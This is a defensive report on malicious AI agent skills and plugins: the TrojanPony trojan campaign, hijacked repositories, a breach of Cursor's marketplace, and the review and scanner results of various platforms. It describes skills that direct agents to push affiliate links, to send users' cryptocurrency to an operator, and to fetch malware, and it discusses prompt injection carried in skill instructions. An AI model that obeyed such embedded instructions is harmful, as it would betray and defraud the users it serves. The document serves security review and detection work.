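On 26 November 2026 the security company AIR reported a campaign it named TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins on GitHub, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies worked like the originals, which were unaffected.

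Installing or using one of the copies started a Windows program under an invented name. The program was the genuine updater for Notepad++, a popular text editor, and had a valid signature from its real developer. When it ran, it loaded the attacker's file from the same folder. That file installed malware that could fetch further components, including one that stole credentials.

The updater's signature was valid because nobody had altered the updater. But a program's signature covers only the program's own file. Programs routinely load shared code from other files, called libraries, and the signature gives no assurance about those files unless the program checks them itself. Someone could have correctly confirmed that the program in the folder came from a known developer and still installed the malware.

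A signature over the whole package would have been more informative. The Notepad++ developer would never have signed the attacker's folder, so the only available signature would have been the attacker's. Bhardwaj's trust score handles this mix of trusted and untrusted components sensibly, because it multiplies trust along the chain of dependencies. If scores run from 0 to 1, a component with a score of 0.9 that depends on one with a score of 0.2 ends up at 0.18, which is lower than either score.

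The attacker's account has since disappeared, but AIR still counted 487 affected repositories on the day of its report, including 413 forks (GitHub copies of a repository). On 29 November, one of the copies was still listed in the skills.sh directory and had passed three automated security audits.

Zahn advises installing skills only from the original author's repository and looking at the files first. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) gives the same advice and calls a Windows executable inside a skill a warning sign. That seems right, since instructions for a coding agent rarely need one.

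### Honest publishers who lose control of an account

Downloading a skill from the author's own repository doesn't protect users if an attacker can change the files there. Later in the TrojanPony campaign, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token, which works in place of a password, to put the same malware into 20 repositories belonging to a real developer. One of them had 3,300 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker also added an automated job to the repositories to collect the secrets their build systems used.

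These seem to have been ordinary code projects, not skills. The argument that attackers will hijack established skill publishers rests largely on what has happened to packages on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python software. The argument is still strong, because skills are kept in the same kinds of repository and protected by the same kinds of credential. Li and colleagues point out that this attack is attractive because a hijacker can send malware as a routine update to people who already trust the publisher, while an impostor has to persuade each user to install something new.

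Whether a signature would expose the hijacker depends on where the publisher keeps the private key. If the notes company keeps its key on a device in the office and signs each release by hand, a thief with the company's GitHub token can change the files but can't produce a valid signature for them. If the build service signs every release automatically, it will sign the thief's version too, and the provenance record will correctly trace that version to the company's repository. A thief who can read the build system's secrets may also find the signing key there. With Sigstore, someone who controls the publisher's login can get a new certificate, although the real publisher could notice it in the public log.

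Automatic signing is probably more common because it is more convenient, so a reviewer should ask how a publisher signs before relying on the signature. An attacker can also claim an account name that its owner has abandoned, which Li and colleagues group with stolen accounts. A reviewer can detect this by checking the signature against the former owner's key, but not by checking the name alone.

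### Harm that is not malware

Two of the skills Unit 42 found on ClawHub made money for their publishers without stealing a password or damaging a computer. The first, money-radar, was presented as an adviser on overseas financial products for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It offered comparisons of brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfer services.

Each time a user asked a question, the skill had the agent first fetch a list of about 60 products from a server the publisher controlled. Every product had an affiliate link, which pays a commission to whoever referred the customer, and the skill instructed the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time, for example to promote whatever paid the highest commission. Because the list was not in the skill's folder, changing it would not have invalidated a signature on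 the skill.

Affiliate links are common and often lawful, and many comparison websites depend on them. Money-radar is harmful because the user asked for advice and received a sales pitch from an agent they had reason to think was working for them. Unit 42 contrasts this with older schemes, which intercept a link somebody was already about to click, whereas money-radar produced the recommendation itself. Unit 42 also notes that the server's address had appeared in earlier malicious campaigns. It gives no figures for how many people followed the advice or what it cost them.

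The second skill, letssendit, directed agents to send their users' cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet for a joint purchase of a new token, SENDIT, whose price would rise as people bought it. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy tokens at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents. The token would then go on public sale, and outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated purchases for genuine demand. The operator could sell at the higher price and leave the others with the losses. Unit 42 calls this front-running and describes the whole scheme as a pump-and-dump, in which promoters inflate a price to sell.

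Some users may have installed letssendit because they wanted to join a group purchase. The harm came from the terms, and some of it fell on outside buyers who had never installed anything. A reviewer who asks only whether a skill steals data or damages the computer could approve both of these. Reviewers also need to ask who profits when the agent follows the instructions, and they need a rule on publishers' undisclosed commercial interests.

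Confirming the publisher's identity wouldn't answer that question either, because a well-known company can have the same conflict of interest as an anonymous one. Zahn mentions that Postman, a well-known maker of tools for software developers, added itself to Claude Code without asking. That is far less serious than taking people's money, but a verified badge would not have prevented it.

### What identity checks would have stopped

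Identity checks still work well against impersonation, which is one of the most common tricks. According to Li and colleagues, lookalike names succeed because neither users nor agents check a publisher's identity cryptographically before choosing a skill. In Liu and colleagues' collection, a single actor was behind more than half of the malicious skills and posed as a different brand each time. A registry that reserved brand names for their owners could have refused those listings.

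An attack on Cursor, a code editor, shows why a signature is a better check than a name. On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the storage behind Cursor's extension marketplace. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a supplier. The key gave access to stored records containing credentials for some of Cursor's internal services. The copies carried the genuine extension's ID, so a user who checked the name would have found nothing wrong.

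Cursor's *Security notice* puts the exposure at about 11 hours and at most 5,000 users. The malware tried to give the attacker lasting remote access, but failed on most machines because its code had errors and it lacked administrator rights. The attacker could write to Cursor's storage, but nothing suggests that they could sign as Anthropic. If each user's editor had checked the download against Anthropic's public key, it would have rejected the altered copies, provided it got the key from somewhere other than the storage under attack.

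Identity checks also help after an attack. A registry that knows which account released a malicious skill can withdraw everything else from that account. If the publisher has uploaded hundreds of skills, this is much quicker than finding each one separately. When Unit 42 reported the five skills it found, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Bans work better when new accounts are hard to get, which they weren't on ClawHub. Tying accounts to a real company or person would make it harder for banned publishers to return and would give victims someone to pursue.

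Applied to the cases above, signatures and publisher verification would have had mixed results:

| Case | Would identity checks have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | In part. They could have blocked lookalike names and made repeat accounts costlier, but not a publisher who was willing to register and sign |
| postmark-mcp | Only for users who insisted on a package from Postmark itself |
| TrojanPony's copied skills | Only for users who insisted on the original author |
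| The 20 hijacked repositories | Only if the developer signed releases with a key that the thief could not use |
| money-radar and letssendit | No. Neither scheme depended on posing as someone else |
| The altered Claude Code extension | Yes, if the user's editor had checked Anthropic's signature |

Whether a publisher check would have stopped postmark-mcp and TrojanPony depends on whom the user was willing to trust. A company that accepted skills only from vendors it already deals with would have kept out both. It would also have kept out most community skills, including those by competent developers who publish under a pseudonym or have no company behind them. A registry that wants to list their work can't use identity as its main test. These developers can still sign their skills, because a signature doesn't require a legal name. The signature would show that version 1.1 was signed with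 the same key as version 1.0, which helps against hijackers, but it wouldn't help the registry decide whether to accept version 1.0.

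## Reviewing submissions by hand: what a reviewer can and cannot establish

After identifying who published a skill, the next step is to read it. Submission review happens once, before a registry lists a skill or a company allows its staff to install it. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, gives an eight-step checklist for this review, and most of the steps would also suit a public registry. Anthropic adds that a skill's author should not review it.

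### How to review a submission

Suppose the company behind the notes formatter submits version 1.0. A reviewer could proceed as follows.

1. Read the description and write down what access the job needs. The formatter needs one transcript, one template and a place to save the result. It needs no network connection and no passwords.
2. Read every text file in the folder, starting with SKILL.md. Anthropic tells reviewers to look for directives to ignore safety rules, hide actions from the user, act differently on particular inputs, or send data out, including through the agent's own replies.
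3. Read the scripts, then run them in isolation to see whether the output fits the description. Note any network addresses, stored keys, and files outside the skill's own folder.
4. List the software packages, other skills and MCP servers that the skill relies on, and find out who publishes each one.
5. Compare the access the skill would use with the list from step 1.
6. Accept the skill, query it or reject it. Record which version and which agent product the decision covers.

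Making the list before reading the files matters because almost any access looks reasonable once a reviewer has seen what a script uses it for. Reviewers should spend at least as much time on the instructions as on the code, since the instructions held 84% of the problems in Liu and colleagues' confirmed malicious skills.

Reviewers can easily overlook a skill's dependencies. Nesbitt (2026) points out that one skill can require packages from npm, pip and several other package managers (programs that download and install software) at once. If the formatter's script uses someone else's document library, that library runs with the same access as the script and may bring in further libraries, and none of that code is in the folder the reviewer has read.

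Anthropic's guide also rates warning signs. Scripts, references to MCP servers, network access, embedded passwords and attempts to manipulate the agent's behaviour are of high concern, while broad file access and instructions to use tools are of medium concern. The harmless notes formatter rates as high concern because it contains a script, so the ratings can help a reviewer decide what to read closely but not whether to approve a skill. Anthropic sensibly asks reviewers to consider combinations too, since a skill that can both read files and use the network can send those files elsewhere.

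*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of skills on two marketplaces, scores a skill's power and its publisher's intent separately, so broad access does not raise the score for malicious intent. A reviewer should also judge the two separately.

In many cases, the reviewer will need to question the publisher. Suppose the formatter's script contacts an outside address, and the company explains that it is checking for a newer template. The reviewer can ask the company to put the template in the package and remove the connection, because the skill is safer without it even if the explanation is true. If the script opened the user's saved browser passwords, no explanation would justify it, and the reviewer should reject the skill and look at the publisher's other submissions.

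### What the platforms promise to check

Few public platforms promise that a person will do all of this. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub is open to publishing, and people mostly get involved later, when users report a skill or moderators put a listing on hold. The routine check is automated. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, it tests whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents fit what users would reasonably expect, and gives the skill a label such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious.

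skills.sh indexes every public skill that people distribute through its open command-line tool. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* names three companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, that supply automated reports on the skills. The site hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search results, but someone with a direct link can still reach the page, where a warning appears before installation.

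Anthropic and OpenAI combine automated checks with human reviewers. Anthropic runs validation and a security scan on each plugin version submitted to its directory, and the version then passes, fails, or goes to a reviewer who reads it. By default, a reviewer must also publish each version that passes, but Anthropic does not specify how closely the reviewer examines it first. On the directory's public page, however, Anthropic describes only a basic automated review of submissions, with additional review for plugins that carry an "Anthropic Verified" badge.

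OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require publishers to verify their identity as an individual or organisation. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes automated checks followed by a team review, and does not allow plugins with hooks in the public directory. If a plugin connects to an MCP server, its publisher must supply five test cases in which it should work and three in which it should decline to act. These cases help the team confirm that the plugin does its advertised job, but they are weaker evidence that it does nothing else, because the publisher chose them.

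GitHub and Microsoft leave much more to the user. In April, GitHub (2026) introduced a command for installing skills. It warns that the skills are "not verified by GitHub" and strongly recommends inspecting them before installation. Microsoft's *Agent plugins in VS Code* tells users to review a plugin's contents and publisher, and warns that trusting a marketplace does not replace that review.

Awesome Copilot, a marketplace that VS Code users can browse, does have human reviewers. In *Automating Intakes to the Awesome Copilot Marketplace*, Powell (2026) explains how he and the other maintainers handle plugins kept in outside repositories. A script first checks that the form is complete, the repository is public, the stated revision exists and the licence is acceptable. Publishers can correct mistakes and rerun the script themselves. A maintainer then judges whether the plugin does what it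 claims, is useful and follows the marketplace's policies.

In *Marketplace security*, Cursor makes the strongest promise, which is to review every plugin by hand before listing it. Cursor can do this partly because it works with a small group of publishers it already trusts. It plans to admit more publishers, and reviewing every plugin will then take more work.

The platforms also differ in how they treat new versions of a skill that people have already installed:

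| Platform | What happens to a new version | Must a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's ClawHub | Automated audit of each release | No |
| skills.sh | Routine automated audits, on no stated schedule | No |
| Anthropic's directory | Validation and a security scan | Yes by default, but Anthropic lets some publishers' later versions go live automatically if they pass |
| OpenAI's directory, skills | A new package with its own checks and review outcome | OpenAI requires approval, but does not specify how much of the review a person does |
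| OpenAI's directory, tools on a publisher's server | Daily automated scan | Not if the change passes |
| Microsoft's VS Code | Microsoft advises users to review changes, but plugins can update automatically | No |
| GitHub's skill command | The command detects changed files but does not vet them | Only the user |
| Awesome Copilot, as Powell describes it | The listing names a specific revision or release tag, and comes up for review again after six months | Yes, at the six-month review |
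| Cursor's marketplace | Manual review of every update | Yes |

Anthropic advises company administrators to treat every update as a new deployment that needs a full security review, which is stricter than the rule for its own directory. A company with 30 approved skills can probably manage that, but it would be much harder for a large public directory.

### The number of submissions

*Context Matters* (2026) gives the size of three marketplaces on 9 March 2026: 18,412 skills on ClawHub, 86,800 on skills.sh and 36,109 on SkillsDirectory. ESET reported that publishers were adding thousands of skills a day.

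Suppose a registry receives 2,000 submissions a day and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 667 hours a day and need about 83 reviewers working eight hours each without breaks. If the registry exempted updates, and these made up 28% of submissions, as they did in ESET's early total, the remaining 1,440 would take 480 hours and need 60 reviewers.

The registry has saved 23 reviewers' salaries, but 560 changes a day now go unread. These may be the worst to skip, because an update can reach people who installed the skill months ago and no longer think about it. The harmful line in postmark-mcp arrived in such an update.

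The result depends heavily on the 20 minutes, which is a guess. Red Hat offers users a five-minute audit of a plugin's repository, and at that speed 21 reviewers could cover all 2,000 submissions. But a writing skill that OpenClaw uses to test its audit system has 91 files, so a reviewer with 20 minutes would have 13 seconds for each. Having two people read every submission independently, as Liu and colleagues did with their flagged skills, would require about 167 reviewers at 20 minutes per reading.

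Reviewers would find nothing malicious in most submissions. If three skills in every thousand are malicious, the 2,000 submissions include six. A reviewer who reads 24 skills a day would come across a malicious one about every 14 working days. It is hard to stay attentive for that long, particularly when the malicious skill looks like another PDF tool.

A registry can also limit how often each publisher submits. Anthropic's directory limits each organisation to ten submissions in 24 hours. Under that limit, the ClawHub publisher with 314 malicious skills would have needed 32 days to submit them all, or many more accounts.

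Small marketplaces run into the same problem. When Awesome Copilot's maintainers started it in July 2025, they hoped for perhaps one contribution a week, according to Microsoft's *Awesome GitHub Copilot just got a website* (2026). By March 2026 it had more than 208 skills and 48 plugins. Two months later, Powell expected manual review to become the bottleneck.

### What careful reading can miss

More reviewers would not solve every problem, because a skill's instructions take effect only when an agent acts on them, and agents differ. Anthropic advises companies to test a skill with every model they use, since its effectiveness varies between models. It also advises testing each skill alongside the others, because a skill with too broad a description can be triggered by requests meant for another.

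Suppose the notes formatter includes an instruction to add helpful background to the minutes. If the agent can read only the transcript, the user gets a few extra sentences, but if it can also open a personnel folder, someone's salary may end up in a document that goes to the whole team. The instruction is the same in both cases, and the publisher may be honest. A company's reviewer can at least ask which folders its own agents can open, but a registry's reviewer is approving the skill for thousands of people with different agents and files.

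Reading a skill may also leave its publisher's intent unclear. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), researchers ran a detector over several marketplaces and reviewed 359 of the skills it flagged. They judged 131 to be malicious, 27 to be false alarms and 80 to be tools for security testing or attack research, whose acceptability depends on the context. The other 121, about a third, remained in dispute after independent review.

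Liu and colleagues' two reviewers rarely disagreed, perhaps because they had logs from the sandbox runs. The two studies used different skills and definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a reviewer should see the results of a test run before giving a verdict. *MalSkills* (2026) supports this. People confirmed 400 of the 620 skills that its detector flagged, and the researchers found that judging a skill often required examining what it downloads later or the wider context in which it runs.

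A compiled program is a long string of machine instructions, and a reviewer with 20 minutes can't tell what it does by reading it. Registries can avoid the problem by refusing compiled files. Cursor's marketplace carries no compiled programs, and ClawHub currently rejects skills that contain compiled Python. Neither rule is much of a burden on honest publishers, because most skills consist of text and short scripts.

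A submission doesn't include remote content, which is anything a skill fetches when it runs. A reviewer can open the address and read what is there, but the approval is then based on what the server returned that day. Money-radar, the financial adviser on ClawHub, fetched its product list at run time.

A rule works better here than closer reading. In its directory policy, Anthropic forbids skills that direct Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from external sources. A reviewer who finds such a direction can reject the skill without guessing what the address will contain later. But money-radar might have complied with this rule, because a list of products is arguably data rather than instructions. It would still have broken the policy's ban on advertisements and paid product placements, but a reviewer would have had to notice the commissions to reject it on that ground.

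### What happens to an approval afterwards

ESET warns that a developer could publish a helpful skill, make it malicious for a day and then change it back before anyone notices. A review at submission offers no protection against this, and a second review six months later would probably find the harmless version. Pinning an installation to one exact version protects users better than more frequent reviews, but someone still has to examine each version before users move to it.

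Users may take a listing to mean more than the reviewer intended. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that a popular marketplace accepted a test skill from the security company AIR, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents by AIR's own count.

The operators do publish warnings. OpenClaw cautions that a Pass does not guarantee that a release is free of risk, and defines the label to mean only that the audit found no visible issue above low risk. The operator of skills.sh declines in its *Terms of use* to guarantee the safety of any skill and tells users to review the source. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, which covers an automated check for companies, includes a similar caution about that check's "pass" result.

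These warnings are accurate, but they may not work. ESET found malicious pages that attackers had published through AI companies' own sites. The pages carried notices such as "unverified", but ESET observes that people often miss or ignore such notices on a domain they trust. A green label beside an install button probably influences users more than a paragraph in the terms of use.

Li and colleagues want operators to state what a review establishes, because a word like "vetted" implies more than a scan can establish. For the notes formatter, a useful label would state that a reviewer read version 1.0 on a given date, ran it in Claude Code and saw no network connections. Users could then see that nobody had checked version 1.1 or tried the skill in another agent. Some publishers would dislike this label because it is less appealing than "verified".

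### The Chrome Web Store as a precedent

Browser extensions, small third-party programs that add features to a web browser, went through much of this earlier. Google opened the Chrome Web Store, its official shop for them, in 2011. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) notes that many users inherently trust the extensions in the store, and that there is evidence that Google vets them.

Two studies from 2024 measured what got through the Chrome Web Store's review. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass examined extensions that contained malware, broke the store's rules or had known security flaws. Almost 350 million users had installed at least one of these extensions, and the ones with malware had stayed in the store for 380 days on average. *Did I Vet You Before?* found that 86% of the extensions that broke the rules closely resembled ones the store had already vetted, and that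 removal took months or even years.

These results show that a large company with years of practice still listed harmful software and was slow to remove it. Vetting may still have prevented some harm, because the studies could not count the extensions that Google turned away or that publishers never submitted. Skill registries are in some ways worse placed than Google, because the skill format doesn't require a declaration of permissions. A Chrome extension must declare the permissions it wants, which a reviewer can compare with its description.

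The 86% figure also suggests that a store can spare its reviewers a lot of repeated reading by comparing each submission with those it has already judged. This should work well for skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names and new authors, and the prolific publisher in Liu and colleagues' study reused text across all 85 of its skills. A reviewer should need to read only one of those 85 closely, because software can find the other 84.

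### Where human judgement is worth its cost

Defenders of manual review argue that people notice things no pattern rule would catch. A rule can flag a script that reads passwords, but there is no obvious way to write one that flags a financial-advice skill for earning commission on its advice. A reviewer who asked who profits from money-radar would have had good grounds to reject it. The same question would have exposed letssendit, which directed agents to send their users' cryptocurrency to the operator. Anthropic and OpenAI now both prohibit advertising and cryptocurrency transfers in their directories, but someone still has to recognise a commission scheme when the publisher calls it a comparison service.

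People are also good at noticing odd requests for access. A notes formatter might need access to a calendar to fill in attendees' names, but it probably has no good reason to request access to a company's cloud servers. A reviewer can ask the publisher why the access is needed and judge the answer.

Powell describes a plugin submission to Awesome Copilot that the publisher corrected several times until it passed automated validation. The maintainers then read the plugin and rejected it, but Powell doesn't say why. The validation checked little beyond the form, the repository and the licence, so the case shows why a person should also look at plugins that pass. It doesn't show that people outperform a security scanner.

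The argument for human review was stronger when the alternative was checking submissions against a list of patterns. ClawHub's automated audit now compares a skill's purpose with its contents and access, which is much the same judgement a human reviewer makes. None of the studies above compared the verdicts of people and language models on the same submissions, so the size of the human advantage remains unclear. There is a good case for having people decide difficult submissions, but a much weaker one for having them read every submission first.

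Human review is therefore most useful after the automated scan and the test run, and before the skill goes live. *SkillScreen* (2026) proposes this kind of review, with a detector that scores each skill's text and sends high-scoring skills to a person. It would need a separate check for scripts, since it does not cover harm that exists only in bundled code.

Suppose the scanner in the illustrative registry flags 4.4% of submissions, the share that matched at least one pattern in Liu and colleagues' collection. Reviewers would then check 88 skills a day. If they spent an hour on each, three times as long as before, 11 people could do the work. Logs from the test run should also help them reach a verdict more often.

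Four more reviewers could read a random 5% of the skills that the scanner did not flag, spending 20 minutes on each skill. This would rarely stop an attack, but without it the registry would have little idea what its scanner was missing. *Beyond Maliciousness* also included unflagged listings in its human review, where they made up 319 of the 410 listings. The study also requires a person to check every change that would lower a skill's threat rating before it takes effect, because wrongly lowering a rating could hide a malicious skill.

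A person should review some submissions even if the scanner finds nothing. These include updates that add a script, network address or dependency; an unknown publisher's first skill, if it asks for broad access; and any skill that handles money. Reviewing them would take more than the 15 reviewers, though probably nowhere near 83. The saving depends on the automated checks sending the right skills to reviewers.

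## Scanning and test-running skills automatically

A registry that receives thousands of submissions a day needs software to pick which ones people should read. The software can look for known malware, apply pattern rules, have a language model read the whole package, compare a skill's stated purpose with its behaviour, or run the skill and record what happens. Most products combine several methods.

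### What each method can see

A malware signature is a recorded feature of a known harmful file, often its hash. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against databases of known bad ones (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*). A match is strong evidence, but new malware has no signature yet, and a malicious skill may contain no malware. VirusTotal describes a ClawHub skill called Yahoo Finance, whose package held almost no code and was not flagged by any antivirus engine. Like the ClawHavoc skills, it relied on a fake prerequisite program, and 16 engines recognised the Mac version of that program. The engines would have caught the skill only if somebody had downloaded the program and scanned it too.

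Pattern rules flag certain kinds of code or text, such as any script that reads saved keys. They are fast and easy to audit, but they also flag harmless skills, many of which read keys or install other software. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compared scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. One rule-based tool raised an average of 11.7 alerts per harmless skill and 6.3 per malicious one, so ranking skills by number of alerts would tend to put the harmless ones first.

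A language model can read the instructions, scripts and settings together. *MalSkills* describes a troubleshooting skill in which the instructions ask the agent to collect diagnostic files, a settings file adds the user's cloud keys, and a script uploads everything collected. Each step could be ordinary support work, so a reader has to connect all three to see the theft. But the verdict depends on the model. When the researchers ran their detector with five different models, it caught between 70% and 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged between 5% and 24% of harmless ones. Text inside a skill can also mislead the model reading it.

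A scanner can automate what a careful human reviewer does by comparing a skill's purpose with its behaviour. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, designed a scanner called SkillLite for small language models. The model reads SKILL.md and lists the access the job should need. Separate tools search the package for sensitive operations, and the model then judges whether the stated job justifies them. For instance, network access is normal for a skill that deploys software, but not for one that formats documents. When the researchers removed the step that works out the purpose, recall on one test set fell from 96.1% to 29.2%.

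This comparison also flags skills from honest publishers who document them poorly. ClawHub's screening labelled a skill for controlling Roku TVs as suspicious because its ways of receiving commands were poorly disclosed, although its publisher was a known OpenClaw maintainer. The label was reasonable, since users would want to know how the skill can receive commands, but it was not evidence of malice. The method is weakest when the harmful action fits the advertised job, and most of SkillLite's remaining errors on real malicious skills were misses of this kind.

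A sandbox test checks a skill by running it and observing what it does, rather than by reading its contents. AI Total, a free service that Zenity (2026) launched in August, has a live agent use the skill in a sandbox baited with fake credentials and sensitive-looking files. The service records the domains contacted, the packages downloaded, the files touched and the agent's actions, and bases its verdict on how these compare with the skill's stated function.

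The fake credentials make the record easier to interpret. A notes formatter has no reason to open a cloud key, so if it opens one and the key then appears in outgoing traffic, the reviewer has very strong evidence of theft. A deployment tool may legitimately send the same key to the cloud provider, so for that skill the key's destination matters more.

Zenity reports finding dozens of malicious skills this way. More than 30% of the dangerous ones used the agent to download and run an attacker's files. One had been installed over 250,000 times and gone undetected for several months. Running skills can therefore expose harm that reading them missed. However, the announcement gives no recall or false-alarm rate, and Zenity sells security products for agents.

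Harmful instructions are harder to confirm in a sandbox than harmful code. *MalSkillBench* generated malicious skills, ran them with a real coding agent, and confirmed the intended attack in 94.5% of the skills with malicious code but only 75.8% of those that relied on prompt injection. The 75.8% includes cases where the agent recognised the attack and refused. Harmful code leaves traces such as opened files and network connections, whereas an instruction may change only what the agent writes. A clean run may therefore mean that the tested agent ignored an instruction that another agent would follow.

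### How the scanners performed in tests

*MalSkillBench* is the largest of the three main detection studies, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The malicious set includes 703 real skills from ClawHub, which two researchers confirmed as malicious by reading them, and 27 from scanner makers' test suites. The researchers generated the other 3,214 with a language model to cover attacks that are rare among real skills. A generated skill counted as malicious if sandbox records showed at least one intended harmful behaviour, or if a second language model judged with enough confidence that such behaviour had occurred. Two reviewers later examined 300 of the generated skills and agreed that all were malicious.

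The study tested 12 scanner configurations made for skills. These six show the range:

| Scanner | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (language model) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

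The scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones. The paper's abstract describes the best scanner as collapsing on prompt injection, but its results show Sentry's scanner catching 97.6% of those attacks. The description better fits competitors such as AI-Infra-Guard, which caught over 99% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those using prompt injection.

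On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls to 74.0%. Most of the real skills sent users to download malware, which VirusTotal is built to recognise. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. The better scanner therefore depends on which attacks a registry expects.

VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate may also be an underestimate. The 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub, and the researchers treated them as harmless partly because they had passed ClawHub's screening. That screening includes VirusTotal, so the selection probably excluded many of the skills VirusTotal would have flagged.

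The study behind *MalSkills* used a much smaller test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills. The researchers recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive and removed duplicates, which left 100. Had they kept the duplicates, one attacker's repeated uploads could have decided the result. The harmless skills were popular ones from ClawHub.

Their detector, also called MalSkills, extracts sensitive operations from every file and traces how data moves between them. It then uses rules and a language model to judge whether the connected operations are malicious. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and flagged five harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with a language model had slightly higher recall (96%) but flagged 23% of the harmless skills on which it gave a clear verdict. When the researchers removed the language model's final judgement from MalSkills, false alarms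 rose from 5% to 49%. The study doesn't give a running cost per skill, but MalSkills turns recurring findings into rules partly to save on calls to the model.

The researchers also ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries, where people confirmed 400 of its 620 flags. Its precision was therefore 65%, down from 95% on the test set. Some drop was inevitable because malicious skills are much rarer in registries. The 220 false alarms were surprisingly few, since the test set's 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 7,500. Popular skills may be harder to judge than ordinary ones because they do more. A false-alarm rate from a test set can be a poor guide to the rate in a registry. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the detector missed among the other 149,488.

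Ou and colleagues tested SkillLite on three collections, using a small language model that ran on their own hardware:

| Test set | Malicious and harmless skills | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench* | 3,944 and 4,000 | 86.9% | 5.1% | 27.4 |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 and 1,643 | 96.1% | 5.0% | 28.5 |
| Liu and colleagues' confirmed skills, with harmless ones from the same registries | 157 and 299 | 73.7% | 4.8% | 19.4 |

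SkillLite used each collection's own definition of "malicious". It left out the 1,014 skills that SkillTrustBench labels "suspicious" to keep the test yes-or-no. Those are presumably the hardest to judge, so the 96.1% would probably be lower if they were included.

SkillLite's 73.7% detection rate may also depend heavily on one actor's template, which produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills. SkillLite caught about 116 of the 157. If those included all 85 from the template, it caught only about 31 of the other 72, or 43%.

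The scanner takes 27.4 seconds per skill, which is fast for one that uses a language model. On the *MalSkillBench* collection, AI-Infra-Guard needed 97.1 seconds per skill, while Cisco's rules alone took 0.1 seconds. Running on one graphics processor, the scanner could check 2,000 submissions in about 15 hours and 100,000 existing skills in about 32 days.

None of these test sets resembles a real registry. Between a third and nearly two thirds of the skills in each are malicious, compared with a few per thousand in ordinary times. The harmless skills are often unusually popular, and the malicious ones are either generated or drawn from a handful of campaigns. The effect of these choices shows up when several teams test the same product. This table gives results for Cisco's scanner without a language model, adding two further test sets, *AgentTrap* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026),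 which is separate from *MalSkillBench* despite the name:

| Test set | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| SkillTrustBench, tested by Ou and colleagues | 71% | 14% |
| *MalSkillBench* | 36% | 10% |
| *AgentTrap* | 29% | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues' skills, tested by Ou and colleagues | 7% | 4% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in settings. *The Devil Wears Markdown*, for example, uses its own cut-off for how many alerts are needed to label a skill malicious. Even so, a buyer learns very little from a vendor's single recall figure. A registry would learn more by running the scanner on a random sample of its own submissions and having people check the results.

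### Why most flags are wrong when malicious skills are rare

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, close to the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Suppose also that a scanner detects 95% of the malicious skills and flags 2% of the harmless ones, which would be an excellent result in any of the tests above.

- It flags 95% of the 160 malicious skills, which is 152, and misses eight.
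- It flags 2% of the 99,840 harmless skills, which is about 1,997.
- It therefore raises 2,149 flags, and 152 ÷ 2,149 is about 7%.

About 93% of the scanner's flags are wrong, even though it rarely misclassifies either harmless or malicious skills. Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones 624 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless skills produces more flags than all the malicious skills combined.

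Applying the published test results to the same registry gives these figures:

| Scanner and test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry with a language model, *MalSkillBench* | 157 | 23,388 | 0.7% |
| SkillLite, same test set | 139 | 5,092 | 2.7% |
| MalSkills, its own test set | 147 | 4,992 | 2.9% |
| VirusTotal, *MalSkillBench* | 35 | 100 | 26% |

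The registry run of MalSkills suggests that real false-alarm rates can be much lower than this, so the table is a caution about relying on test results, not a forecast of real rates.

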